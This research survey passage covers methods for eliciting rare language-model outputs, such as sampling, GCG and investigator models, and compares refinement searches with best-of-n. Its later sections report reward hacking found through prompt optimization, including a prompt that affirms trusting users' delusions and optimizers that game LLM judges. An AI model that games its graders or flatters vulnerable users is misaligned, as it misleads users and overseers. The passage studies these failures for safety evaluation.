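Harmful answers were often less rare than they seemed, even when the prompt wasn't reworded. Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful questions, and it answered 1.6 percent of them harmfully when they took its top-ranked token at every step. When they drew 10,000 samples per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent. An output with one chance in 10,000 has only about 13 bits of surprisal, so a rewording doesn't have to remove much surprisal to make it likely.

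They also showed how to use a sample of prompts to predict how risky the worst of n new prompts will be. If a share F of prompts has a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n random prompts exceeds τ is 1 − Fⁿ. For example, if one prompt in 1,000 exceeds τ, the chance of finding at least one among 1,000 random prompts is about 63 percent. Predictions from 30 percent of the rewordings closely matched the results for the other 70 percent. Like the forecasts by Jones and colleagues, this method works only for new prompts from the same source as the sample.

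### Are found prompts strange?

Some searches return text that no person would write. Melamed and colleagues looked for garbled prompts that have the same effect as readable ones. They sampled 100 answers to a readable prompt, then used GCG to search for another prompt that made those answers as likely as possible. For comparison, they asked GPT-4 to guess the prompt from the same answers. The table gives the KL divergence between the answers to each new prompt and those to the original.

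| Original prompt | GPT-4's readable guess | Garbled twin |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that AI could cause | 14.0 | 4.3 |
| How stars form | 16.3 | 4.4 |
| A data model for a car-sharing driver | 15.9 | 1.6 |
| Associations with the word "eternity" | 12.9 | 3.9 |
| Two ways to aerate soil | 19.4 | 3.7 |

The twin mixed word fragments such as "Produ" and "efect" with Cyrillic letters. Its divergence of 4.4 nats means that a typical answer to the question about stars is roughly 80 times less likely after the twin than after the original. The answer is roughly 12 million times less likely after GPT-4's guess, which asked what leads to the creation of new stars, than after the original.

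Across 100 prompts, the twin matched the original prompt's answers more closely than GPT-4's guess did 92 percent of the time when the search started from that guess. When the search started from arbitrary tokens, the figure was only 54 percent. A search can therefore get closer than one readable guess, but this doesn't show that garbled prompts work better than readable ones, since the original was readable and matched its own answers perfectly.

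When Melamed and colleagues added a term to reward fluent prompts, the results matched less well than those from the unrestricted search, but they still beat GPT-4's guess 81 percent of the time.

In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) compared the tokens in such prompts with the training text for two models, Pythia-1.4B and a small model trained on children's stories. Optimized prompts used rarer tokens than readable prompts did, and used them more evenly. For Pythia, the normalized entropy was 0.93 for optimized prompts and 0.80 for readable ones, where 1 means that all tokens are equally common. Melamed and colleagues suggest that rare tokens may give a search a stronger signal to follow because the model has had little training on them.

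Rare tokens also have high surprisal. A token that makes up a millionth of the training text has about 20 bits of surprisal unless the text before it makes it more likely, so three such tokens are enough to raise the ceiling on the probability of a 2⁻⁶⁰ event to 1.

Optimized prompts also differed from readable ones inside the models. A simple classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy from a few internal activations, although the two kinds led to similar outputs. An odd prompt is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour it produces is odd. For example, explaining how stars form is ordinary behaviour for a chatbot, but the garbled prompt had far more surprisal than was needed to produce that explanation.

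### Why searches end in gibberish

The number of possible prompts largely explains why these searches find gibberish. With a vocabulary of 128,000, there are about 2¹⁷⁰ strings of ten tokens. At 3 bits per token, only about 2³⁰ of them are ordinary text. If even a tiny share of the rest has the desired effect, effective gibberish vastly outnumbers effective sentences, and a search that scores only the effect does not favour sentences.

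Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) make this argument in Bayesian terms in *BAYESPROMPT*. A search for a question q that leads to an answer a usually minimizes −log P(a | q), the surprisal of the answer given the question. They add −log P(q), the surprisal of the question itself, and minimize the sum. By the chain-rule bound, this sum can never fall below the surprisal of the answer in text that the model writes on its own.

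Their program starts with a question written by a second model they trained to work backward from answers. It then replaces, inserts or deletes a few tokens at a time, and accepts or rejects each change at random, with odds that favour a smaller sum. In the long run, each question comes up about as often as the model would have written it before that answer.

They tested this on 371 trivia questions with a model of one billion weights. GCG without the extra term made the answers more likely than the real questions did, but its prompts had almost no fluency. The new method's prompts were slightly less effective than the real questions at making the answers likely, but they were the most fluent of any method tested. An AI judge found them the most plausible for 329 of the 371 answers. The judge was instructed to consider naturalness, so this result is partly another measure of fluency.

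The starting point also affected fluency. GCG with the fluency term still produced gibberish when it started from random tokens, but its prompts were much more fluent when it started from the backward model's question. So some of the gibberish arose because the search got stuck.

*ADAPT* (2026) found signs of the same problem in a search for prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside a model. GCG usually got stuck on incoherent strings, but human raters could make sense of nearly all the prompts with the highest activations. So for some goals, the best prompts are readable, but a crude search fails to find them.

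Text with words missing falls between sentences and gibberish. Wang, Hu and Bing (2025), in *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, improved prompts by deleting tokens from them. In one trial, InstructGPT's accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems was 86.7 percent with the prompt "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer" and 81.5 percent with the deleted words "this", "to be" and "have the" restored.

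Most of the experiments removed tokens from prompts of worked examples, and the pruned prompts often matched or beat those from other optimizers. Deleting tokens at random rarely worked as well as a search that built on its best earlier deletions, and the gap widened with longer prompts. A search can therefore improve results with an ungrammatical prompt whose words all come from an ordinary one.

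Prompts tend to stay readable when a language model writes the candidates during the search. In *GFlowPO* (2026), the optimized prompts spelled out rules that the handwritten prompts had left implicit. But the tasks were ordinary, and the more important test is whether readable prompts can also bring out behaviour that developers trained a model to avoid.

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained "investigator" models to write a prompt for any given target output. An investigator first learns to predict the prompt from the response, using ordinary prompt-response pairs. Further training then rewards prompts that make the target output more likely, along with fluency and variety. If the fluency and variety terms both have a weight of 1, the ideal investigator writes each prompt exactly as often as it would precede the target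 output in text written by the target model.

The investigators got Llama-3.1 8B to produce false claims, harmful answers and signs of disordered personality, at rates between 80 and 100 percent with 25 attempts per target. Their prompts were in natural language and at most 128 tokens long. This earlier method therefore combined fluency with strong effects, at least when a search can include training a model for the purpose, although Nando Tezoh and colleagues write that no earlier method did.

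A harmless example from Li and colleagues shows two kinds of prompt that can make an unlikely output likely. To get the words "over the lazy dog", an investigator can write "Repeat after me: over the lazy dog" or "The quick brown fox jumps". The first prompt contains the target, so its own surprisal has to include most of the target's. The second works without containing the target because the two halves of the sentence so often occur together. If no common text led up to the target, the investigator would have fewer low-surprisal prompts to choose from.

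### What a readable prompt reveals

The bound also limits how low the baseline probability b can be. If a prompt with s bits of surprisal produces a behaviour with probability P, then b is at least 2⁻ˢ · P. So if a 30-bit prompt produces a behaviour half the time, the behaviour's baseline probability is at least 2⁻³¹, or about one in two billion. An estimate of 2⁻⁶⁰ would be too low for the baseline, even if it were right for the reference context. People query language models billions of times a day, so a behaviour this rare could occur daily if their messages resembled the text that the model itself writes.

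According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the research lab Transluce has used models trained to write realistic prompts to develop a "propensity bound", a lower limit on how often a behaviour occurs. Such work treats an effective prompt as evidence about ordinary use as well as a way to attack a model.

The inference works only if the prompt is short as well as readable. A fluent prompt of 128 tokens at 3 bits each has 384 bits, so the bound implies only that the baseline probability is at least 2⁻³⁸⁵, which rules out almost nothing. A page of good English can therefore make even an extremely rare output likely without breaking the bound, and the fluency of an investigator's prompts does not by itself prove that the behaviour was common.

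Testing variations of the prompt can tell us more about the baseline. The derivation also works for a set of prompts of the same length, with the set's total probability in place of 2⁻ˢ and the average effect in place of P. Suppose a 60-bit prompt works half the time, and so do 2³⁰ other wordings that are each about as likely. Together they have a probability of about 2⁻³⁰, so the baseline is again at least about 2⁻³¹. If changing a word makes the effect disappear, the behaviour may be extremely rare under other prompts.

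Anthropic draws a similar distinction in describing "abstractive red-teaming", which searches for categories of user queries that lead to bad behaviour. Users are unlikely to send the exact text of a single optimized prompt, but a category covers many queries they might send.

By this standard, the xenophobia question counts against the reference context much more than it counts against the idea that search results stay near a model's ordinary text. The harmful answers had a probability of around one percent or more when averaged over everyday rewordings, so they were already part of the models' ordinary behaviour, but a tester who relied on the original wording would have missed them.

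## Does feeding selected outputs back reach further than sampling more?

Best-of-n sampling selects one output and stops. A search can instead put the selected output into the context, ask the model to improve or continue it, and select again. The search therefore changes the context each round using only the model's own outputs.

### A ceiling that multiplies

Suppose a search draws k candidates per round, adds the highest-scoring one to the context, and repeats this for T rounds. We can compare this with a chain without selection, in which the model writes one candidate per round and always passes it on to the next round.

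1. Within a round the context is fixed, so the bound on best-of-n applies. A candidate wins with at most k times the probability that the model gives it in that context.
2. Multiplying over the rounds, a particular sequence of T winners has at most kᵀ times the product of those probabilities.
3. That product is the probability that the chain without selection writes the same sequence.
4. Adding up all the sequences that end in a feared output, the search ends in one with at most kᵀ times the chain's probability.

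The cost is only kT draws. The table shows ways to spend 90 draws.

| Rounds | Candidates per round | Highest possible increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 times |
| 2 | 45 | 2,025 times |
| 9 | 10 | 1 billion times |
| 30 | 3 | 2 × 10¹⁴ times |
| 90 | 1 | none |

For a fixed number of draws, three candidates per round give the highest ceiling. If the search can also keep the old winner when none of the k new candidates beats it, each round has k + 1 options, and nine rounds of ten candidates allow an increase by a factor of about 2.4 billion.

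One round of 90 draws gains at most 6.5 bits of surprisal, while nine rounds of ten draws, feeding each round's winner back into the prompt, can gain up to 30 bits. By the surprisal bound, a prompt that makes an output a billion times likelier must have at least 30 bits of surprisal itself, and a search in rounds may be able to build such a prompt from nine winners.

For a search in rounds, the fourth premise of the anchoring argument, that n is far smaller than 1/p, therefore has to change. Instead, kᵀ must be far smaller than 1/p, where p is now the chance of a feared output in the chain without selection. A tester can sample that chain, but would need billions of runs to confirm that an output turns up less than once in a billion runs.

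### When a search gets near the ceiling

The search gains a factor close to k in every round only if progress raises the score long before the search reaches the goal. Suppose the goal is a nine-digit code, the model writes one digit per round, and all digits are equally likely. Without selection, the chain writes the code once in a billion runs.

If the score counts how many digits are right so far, ten candidates include the correct next digit 65 percent of the time. The search gets all nine digits right about 2 percent of the time, roughly 20 million times as often as the chain does. A search that could retry a failed digit would need 90 draws on average to complete the code.

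If the score stays at zero until the whole code is right, the first eight choices are arbitrary and only the last round helps. The search then succeeds about 6.5 times in a billion, while ninety independent guesses at the whole code would succeed 90 times in a billion, so sampling more is the better use of the draws here. Selection may also do worse than chance if early steps that don't lead to a solution score higher than those that do.

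The count leaves out information from outside the model. If the lock displayed the next digit after each failure, a model that read the display could open it without any selection. The bound would still hold, but only relative to a chain that sees the same display, and that chain already succeeds. GEPA's grader provides similar information by returning the correct answer along with the score. Experiments with feedback therefore need to separate the effect of selection from the effect of the information in the comments.

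### Multilevel splitting

Statisticians have long used the same structure to measure rare events. To estimate how often a bridge fails under random loads, for example, one could simulate millions of loads and count the failures. Multilevel splitting reaches the failures in stages, and Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, describe how it works. With 1,000 samples and a cut at the top tenth, the steps are:

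1. Draw 1,000 samples from the original distribution and score each one by how close it comes to the event.
2. Set a threshold that the top 100 reach, and discard the rest.
3. Make small random changes to the survivors, rejecting any change that takes a sample below the threshold, until there are 1,000 samples again. A further acceptance rule keeps the samples distributed as the original ones would be above the threshold.
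4. Repeat until at least 100 samples reach the event itself.

The estimated probability is the share of the last 1,000 samples that reach the event, multiplied by one tenth for each threshold passed. With five thresholds and a final share of one tenth, the estimate is one in a million. This takes 5,500 evaluations: 1,000 for the initial samples and 900 for the new samples at each threshold. Direct sampling would need about 100 million evaluations to produce the event 100 times.

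Each threshold keeps the top tenth and preserves the relative weights, so it works like a quantilizer with q = 1/10. After five thresholds, the samples are roughly what a quantilizer with q = 1/100,000 would produce. The guarantee has weakened to a bound of 100,000 times the base distribution's expected harm, after only a few thousand evaluations.

Unlike an ordinary search, splitting keeps track of how rare its samples are, but it depends on the same condition. If samples just above one threshold are no closer to the event than the rest, the later stages gain nothing by starting from them.

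### RARETRAP

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied a version of splitting to current language models. Their method, RARETRAP, selects and modifies prompts instead of outputs. It needs only the model's replies, so it works on commercial models too.

Splitting requires a starting distribution, and there is no standard one over prompts, so RARETRAP builds one from the token embeddings of a small "surrogate" model. It draws 200 random numbers and turns them into 40 vectors with a fixed mapping that uses the average and spread of the surrogate's embeddings. It then replaces each vector with the nearest token. The resulting 40-token prompt need not read like a sentence. To modify a prompt slightly, RARETRAP makes small changes to the 200 numbers.

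Eshra and colleagues measured two behaviours that waste computing power. Over-generation is a reply of at least 20,000 tokens, and degenerate repetition is a reply in which nearly all the short word sequences are repeats. They tested ten open models for both behaviours, but tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only for over-generation. The table gives some of the estimates with Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate.

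| Model | Over-generation | Repetition | Evaluations for over-generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% | 200 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16% | 22.5% | 200 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.2% | 5.0% | 1,900 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | not measured | 1,900 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% | 0.61% | 2,800 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.13% | 5.7% | 2,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.034% | not measured | 3,700 |

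The method was most useful in the run on Claude. A tenth of the first 1,000 prompts led to replies of at least 878 tokens. The next two thresholds, each also reached by a tenth of the samples, were 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the last 1,000 samples reached 20,000. The estimated probability of a reply that long is therefore 0.1³ × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. Direct sampling would be expected to produce about one such reply in 3,700 samples.

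The runs with only 200 evaluations provide less evidence, because the behaviours were common enough to require no splitting. RARETRAP stopped there whenever at least 20 of the first 200 prompts triggered the behaviour, which happened in 16 of the 40 measurements on open models. The rarest events in the study had a probability of about one in 4,000, so the compounding is real but covers only three factors of ten. Reply length is also an unusually helpful score, since a model that has written 8,000 tokens of confused text is visibly on the way to 20,000, whereas a dangerous plan may have no such early signs.

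Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with direct sampling in four configurations and found that the average estimates agreed. They make no claim about RARETRAP's accuracy for much rarer events. Ties in the scores can bias its estimates, and in one run with a different setting, the threshold stayed at 275 tokens for two levels. The researchers give no estimate for that run.

Users would not encounter these rates, which depend on the artificial prompt distribution. Changing the surrogate sometimes changed an estimate by a factor of up to about a hundred. For Nemotron-Nano-9B, the probability of over-generation was 54.5 percent with prompts built from the model's own embeddings and 0.93 percent with prompts built from Qwen's. Eshra and colleagues call the results controlled reference measures, useful for comparing models on the same prompts. Safety filters complicate that comparison for commercial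 products. Claude's filter blocked 73 percent of the initial prompts but only about 30 percent of those in the last level, because splitting favoured prompts that got through.

### Estimating events that nobody has seen

Research on this problem in language models began with tiny networks. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how often a random input makes a particular token the model's top choice. They used transformers with one, two or four layers and tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured the true probabilities with about four billion random inputs, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

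Importance sampling methods search for inputs that favour the token and correct for having searched. Activation extrapolation methods use the network's internal activations on ordinary inputs to extrapolate to the rare case. Both beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did better of the two. But it must find at least one input that produces the token. If the search fails, the estimate is usually zero, which makes the model look safe. Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because it might detect a risk that no search can find.

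Parulekar and Liu combined the two ideas by running multilevel splitting on the activations, where small changes are easier to make than in text, because the smallest change to text replaces a whole token. Their method reduced the number of zero estimates. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it beat Wu and Hilton's best extrapolation method on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, Wu and Hilton's method could win because it tended to overestimate. Splitting on activations relies on a fitted model of which activations are normal, and it produces a probability but no prompt that anyone could test.

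In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), Dorman, Gillman and colleagues study whole outputs after a fixed prompt, using a model with eight million weights that writes children's stories. Their sampler cuts a story, keeps the beginning and lets the model write a new ending. It accepts or rejects the result in a way that favours unusual stories, such as ones that are very hard to read, and later corrects for this bias. The sampler feeds selected outputs back, since each accepted beginning becomes the context for the next attempt. So far they have used it on a model small enough to generate millions of samples with little compute.

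### Refinement against best-of-n

Several teams have compared feeding outputs back with best-of-n for solving problems. In *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (2025), Lee, Fischer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a method called Mind Evolution on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The method keeps a population of draft solutions, and a program scores each draft against the requirements. Drafts with high scores are more likely to become starting points for new ones. The model criticizes these drafts, using the program's comments, and then writes a revised version.

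Best-of-n and Mind Evolution could each generate up to 800 candidates. A third method, sequential revision, revised each of ten drafts separately for up to 80 turns, also using the checker's comments. The table gives the percentage of problems solved and the average cost per problem.

| Task | Best-of-n | Sequential revision | Mind Evolution | Cost of best-of-n | Cost of Mind Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
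| TravelPlanner (trips with a budget and preferences) | 55.6 | 82.8 | 95.6 | $0.47 | $0.29 |
| Trip Planning (routes through several cities) | 77.2 | 74.4 | 96.2 | $0.10 | $0.17 |
| Meeting Planning | 69.4 | 62.0 | 85.0 | $0.39 | $0.52 |
| StegPoet (hiding a coded message in a text) | 1.0 | 19.8 | 46.5 | $0.19 | $0.33 |

Mind Evolution did best on all four tasks, though it cost more than best-of-n on three of them. Sequential revision cost $2.50 to $3.30 per problem and still did worse than best-of-n on two tasks. Lee and colleagues rarely saw revision improve a draft after 80 turns.

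Much of the gain on TravelPlanner came from outside information. The problems don't state some requirements, such as returning to the city of departure, and a model can learn these only from the checker's comments. A version of Mind Evolution solved 76.1 percent of the problems without these comments and 91.1 percent with them. A version that lacked the comments, the criticism step and some of the task-specific instructions solved 46.1 percent, which is less than best-of-n, so selecting and rewriting drafts was not enough by itself.

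*RefineBench* (2025) shows how much comments can contribute. When models had to find their own mistakes, the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 31.3 percent. When they were told what to fix, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 94.3 percent by the third turn and o3-mini reached 98.2 percent by the fifth.

Counting candidates also leaves out the tokens a model uses to read a draft before revising it. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) analysed 600 runs of three evolutionary methods that write programs for five tasks. A proposal from these methods used about six times as many tokens as an independent sample, so they gave sampling about six times as many attempts. They also removed programs that had exploited the scorer. In 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method, the evolutionary method's best score was then at most 5 percent higher than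 sampling's, and in one of those 12 it was slightly lower. The other three combinations all involved the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points placed so that the smallest triangle among them is as large as possible. On that problem, the evolutionary methods' best scores were 23 to 28 percent higher. Oved and colleagues attribute this larger lead to the fact that a good program for the problem can be improved for a long time.

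Programs that score only slightly higher can still be much less likely to turn up through sampling. On circle packing, two of the evolutionary methods finished 4 percent ahead of sampling, whose best score had improved by 0.00 percent the last time the number of samples doubled. At that rate, no realistic amount of extra sampling would catch up. The comparison also stopped while the evolutionary methods were still improving, so their leads are lower bounds. A 4 percent gain may not justify the trouble for an engineer, but it matters for the anchoring argument because the programs that achieved it may be extremely rare among independent samples.

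In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) tested almost exactly the search described at the start of this section, passing only the best program so far from one round to the next. Their best result on packing 26 circles into a square came after 14 rounds of 512 candidates. Drawing all 7,168 candidates in a single round could make an output at most 7,168 times more likely, while 14 rounds could make it at most about 2¹²⁶ times more likely. When methods were compared with equal numbers of outputs, only versions of this method reached the top scores on circle packing, and it also did best on a problem posed by Erdős.

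Two smaller comparisons also favour feeding selected outputs back. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) compared methods for writing programs that manage mobile networks, giving each method 64 proposals. Independent sampling gained little after the first few, while evolution, which used 16 initial programs and 12 rounds of four, kept improving. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), GPT-5 proposed ways to train a small language model faster. Search and best-of-n started out level, but search led from the second batch of 80 onwards.

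### Where refinement stalls

Beck and colleagues' method did no better than sampling on a problem about sets of whole numbers. The starting program looked only at numbers below 250, while the best known sets contain numbers that may run into the millions. Improving that program step by step did not move the search out of the wrong region. A later run did better with a different model, no starting program, more time for each program to run, and a hint about what good solutions look like. All of these changed at once, so it is unclear how much each one helped.

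The formula kᵀ also favours many rounds with few candidates, but experiments don't consistently support this. For trips through ten cities, Lee and colleagues scored 87.5 percent with ten rounds, 82.5 percent with five larger rounds and 85.0 percent with thirteen smaller ones. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), Oved, Pony and colleagues varied the number of separate runs and the length of each. On one scheduling task, one method did best with 32 runs of 60 steps, although each run could have had 200. With a tenth of the budget, the same method did best with four long runs, while another method did best with 36 short ones.

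Refinement does worst without an outside score for selecting what to pass on. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tested models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. In one method, Self-Refine, the model criticizes and rewrites its own answer three times. The baseline used the same number of generated tokens to produce independent answers and returned the most common one. In 36 comparisons covering seven methods, no method was reliably better than this baseline, and in ten of the comparisons the method was reliably worse. At 7 billion parameters, Self-Refine trailed the baseline by 3.6 and 6.3 points on the two sets of problems.

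Self-Refine is the chain without selection, because it always passes on its latest rewrite. In the formula k is therefore 1, and the ceiling is 1 however many rounds it runs. Any improvement has to come from the model's criticism of its own output, and small models are bad at this. Another method, Reflexion, retries only if the model judges its answer wrong. The smallest model never retried, because it judged all its answers correct.

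*Contextual Drag* (2026) found that wrong drafts in the context can also do harm, because they bias later attempts towards similar errors. GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate as it kept refining its answers, while majority voting over independent answers kept improving. The mixture account predicts this, because a wrong draft is evidence that the text comes from a source that makes such mistakes. A search builds on bad drafts in the same way as good ones, so errors accumulate when nothing removes the bad drafts.

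## Does prompt search exploit a flawed score as training does?

A search needs an outside score to decide what to keep, and that score can be wrong. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses the term reward hacking for behaviour that maximizes a stand-in for a goal while damaging or bypassing the goal. The best-known cases come from reinforcement learning. Prompt search can also cause reward hacking, even in a model with no habit of gaming scores and without changing its weights, because the search keeps whichever prompt scores highest, and that prompt may tell the model to exploit the score.

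Suppose a grader gives honest answers 0.6 on average, but gives 1.0 to any answer that mentions "industry standards". Under the starting prompt, the model uses the phrase once in 10,000 answers, so best-of-ten returns such an answer at most once in 1,000 tries. Adding the instruction "always mention industry standards" to the prompt raises the average score to nearly 1.0, which beats a prompt that improves the honest answers to 0.8. The search has to find that instruction only once, and the grader's comments may suggest it. Agrawal and colleagues consider it an advantage that GEPA's feedback can include the internal workings of the reward function, but the same details can reveal a flaw in that function.

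*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a very similar case in a commercial system. One language model checked contracts, a second judged its explanations against those of human reviewers, and an optimizer rewrote the first model's prompt. The optimizer added an instruction to wrap every explanation in boilerplate full of terms the judge tended to reward. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, while the first model's precision at finding defects didn't change.

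Staying close to the model's usual outputs doesn't reliably prevent a search from exploiting a flawed score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives an example with three equally likely outputs, all worthless, where the scorer mistakenly gives the second a 1. Changing the probabilities to 70, 15 and 15 percent is a shift of 0.28 nats and lowers the average unearned score from 0.33 to 0.15. Changing them instead to 33, 40 and 27 percent is a shift of only 0.013 nats but raises the unearned score to 0.40. If an exploit is already fairly common in the reference context, a search can use it while staying close to the model's usual outputs.

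### Three scores with deliberate flaws

Biddulph and Carroll, in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (2026), gave GEPA and reinforcement learning the same flawed scores to optimize. They built three environments:

- **Hinted MMLU** uses multiple-choice questions from a well-known test. Half of them come with a hint that points to a wrong answer. The score rewards following the hint where there is one and answering correctly otherwise.
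- **Targeted Sycophancy** has simulated users who ask about mistaken or speculative ideas. Notes on past conversations show that some users follow AI advice uncritically and others check it. The score rewards agreeing with the trusting users' false beliefs.
- **Word Chain** asks for a chain of words in which each pair forms a phrase, such as "rock", "roll", "dice". The model must also criticize its own chain. A grader reads the criticism and may reject links because of it, so the score rewards a model for insisting that its work has no faults.

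In the sycophancy environment, GEPA produced a long system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. It instructed the model to scan the notes and sort users into "skeptics" and "believers". Skeptics should be told that no scientific evidence supports their suspicion and that they might seek therapy. For believers, the prompt described the suspicion as "objectively true and supported by hidden knowledge or advanced tech" and recommended encryption or shielding. In the prompt's sample answers, a skeptic is told that the tiles in their home are not tracking them, while a believer is told that industrial surveillance is a documented reality.

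Biddulph and Carroll then compared how clearly the two methods revealed the exploit. For GEPA, they checked whether the prompt described it. For reinforcement learning, they checked whether the model mentioned it in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. In all three environments, the large majority of prompts that caused frequent hacking described the exploit, while trained models that hacked about as often mentioned it less consistently. In the sycophancy environment, the trained models only sometimes acknowledged that they didn't believe the user's delusion, and very rarely mentioned treating more trusting users differently.

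The test somewhat favoured GEPA, because Biddulph and Carroll deliberately chose exploits that a model can carry out without reasoning about them. They note that hacking a programming task usually takes planning, which tends to show up in the chain of thought.

Much of the sycophancy prompt concerned style, such as heavy use of bold type and a fixed form of greeting. Biddulph and Carroll developed an automatic way to remove text that doesn't contribute to the score. It deleted most of the style rules and left the instructions for sorting users and giving two opposite responses, which made the exploit easier to see.

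Biddulph and Carroll used a language model in a separate step, which they call sanitization, to delete the instructions that described the exploit and keep the rest. The flawed score generally fell, true performance rose and the model hacked less often. So the optimized prompts contained some useful advice along with the exploits, and the advice could be kept without them. When they sanitized the shortened sycophancy prompt as an illustration, little remained except the advice to cite psychology and suggest therapy.

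In two of the three environments, no prompt that GEPA found scored as high as reinforcement learning did. Biddulph and Carroll narrowed the gap by showing GEPA example responses from a "teacher", a model trained on the same task with reinforcement learning. The examples helped even without the teacher's chain of thought. This offers a way to put some of what a trained model has learned into words. But some of the remaining gap may come from strategies that the prompt leaves out, and reading the prompt would not reveal them.

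### Is a readable prompt an understood one?

Biddulph and Carroll's results support an optimistic view of prompt search. The weights stay the same, so whatever the search has learned must be in the prompt. One run yields one prompt, which a person can read in full before anyone uses it. A chain of thought appears only as the model works on each task, so reading one can't rule out surprises on rare inputs. A person can also delete anything objectionable from the prompt, whereas nobody knows how to remove a single strategy from a model's weights.

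On the pessimistic view, choosing a prompt is safer than training only if one understands what the prompt makes the model do. Someone who keeps revising prompts until the outputs look better, without knowing why they do, faces the same problem as someone using reinforcement learning. On the mixture account, this could happen even with a prompt in plain English, because the prompt serves as evidence about what kind of text comes next, and people can read it without knowing what the model infers from it.

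Some exploits are easy to spot. In an early prototype by Wahi, an optimizer revised the prompt of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, aiming to bring its ratings closer to those of experts. The optimizer replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies became unusable, and the software silently replaced each one with a rating of 3. Because 3 was closer to the experts' average than the original judge's ratings were, the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system promoted the new prompt. A human audit caught the problem, which almost anyone who read the prompt would have noticed.

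Biddulph and Carroll found that sanitization sometimes removed the main description of an exploit but left text that still encouraged it. In one case, the hint was a fake Python script that seemed to grade the answer, and the sentence "You are a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made the model copy the script's answer more often. In the sycophancy environment, an instruction to use jargon like "Quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the model endorse users' beliefs with pseudoscience. Examples of the bad behaviour had a similar effect without any explicit instruction. Hacking still fell in these cases, but not to zero. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful human reader could probably notice such passages.

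In Wahi's later system, a language model reviewed each proposed edit for whether it was general, concise and workable, and the system then tested the edited prompt. Over about 50 rounds, six edits passed the review but lowered the pass rate enough for the system to undo them. One cut the rate from 88.9 to 33.3 percent. Most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases, but repeating an unchanged test usually moved the result by one case at most, so chance is unlikely to explain a drop that large. These edits lowered the score rather than exploiting it, but they show that a reviewer can approve a prompt without foreseeing its effect.

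Separate runs can also produce very different descriptions of the same trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) searched for prompts that would put into words a trait hidden in training data, which had been selected using a prompt for extreme sycophancy. The paper ran three searches with one small model. One resulting prompt included a plain instruction to agree with everything the user says, another began "Sure, tell me how awesome this is", and the third asked for mean replies. Their auditing scores were 1.0, 0.9 and 0.0, so anyone who had run only the third search would have got the wrong idea of what the data taught.

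An optimized prompt can also leave out an exploit that the model already uses, because the prompt describes what the search added to the model's behaviour, not the habits already in its weights. In an early version of Word Chain, the model often skipped the self-criticism before any optimization, so the search didn't need to find a prompt that told it to. Biddulph and Carroll had to reword the task so that the model would start out honest.

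### Does readability survive stronger optimization?

Optimized prompts tend to get longer. Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) measured this in *PrefPO* on 148 writing instructions that GPT-4o did not follow reliably, such as a request for a text of at least 50 sentences. They compared TextGrad, an established optimizer, with their own method, PrefPO, and a version of it that makes only minimal changes. A language model rated how readable, well specified and maintainable the resulting prompts were, and flagged "prompt hacking", meaning edits that game the criteria in undesirable ways.

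| Method | Instructions followed in all 20 runs | Length compared with the original | Prompts flagged for hacking | Quality rating out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrefPO, minimal changes | 75.7% | 2.2 times | 31% | 5.26 |
| PrefPO | 82.4% | 4.7 times | 37% | 5.16 |
| TextGrad | 84.5% | 14.7 times | 86% | 2.76 |

The methods with higher scores produced longer prompts with more apparent hacking. But this compares different methods, not weaker and stronger runs of the same method, and TextGrad's two-point lead over PrefPO could be due to chance. The hacking was also mild. For example, TextGrad changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65", which satisfies the original request but restricts the answer unnecessarily. The judge also flagged 12.8 percent of the original prompts, so the differences between methods are more informative than the absolute rates.

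Biddulph and Carroll never saw GEPA produce a prompt that they couldn't interpret at all. They acknowledge that searches such as GCG can steer a model with random-looking tokens, but don't expect this of GEPA unless someone trains the model that writes its prompts to write illegibly. They also suggest improving GEPA by training that model with reinforcement learning. If the reward were only its prompts' score, nothing would favour clear wording, and the prompts might become harder to read without anyone intending it. Singhal and colleagues suggest including the quality of the prompt in such a reward.

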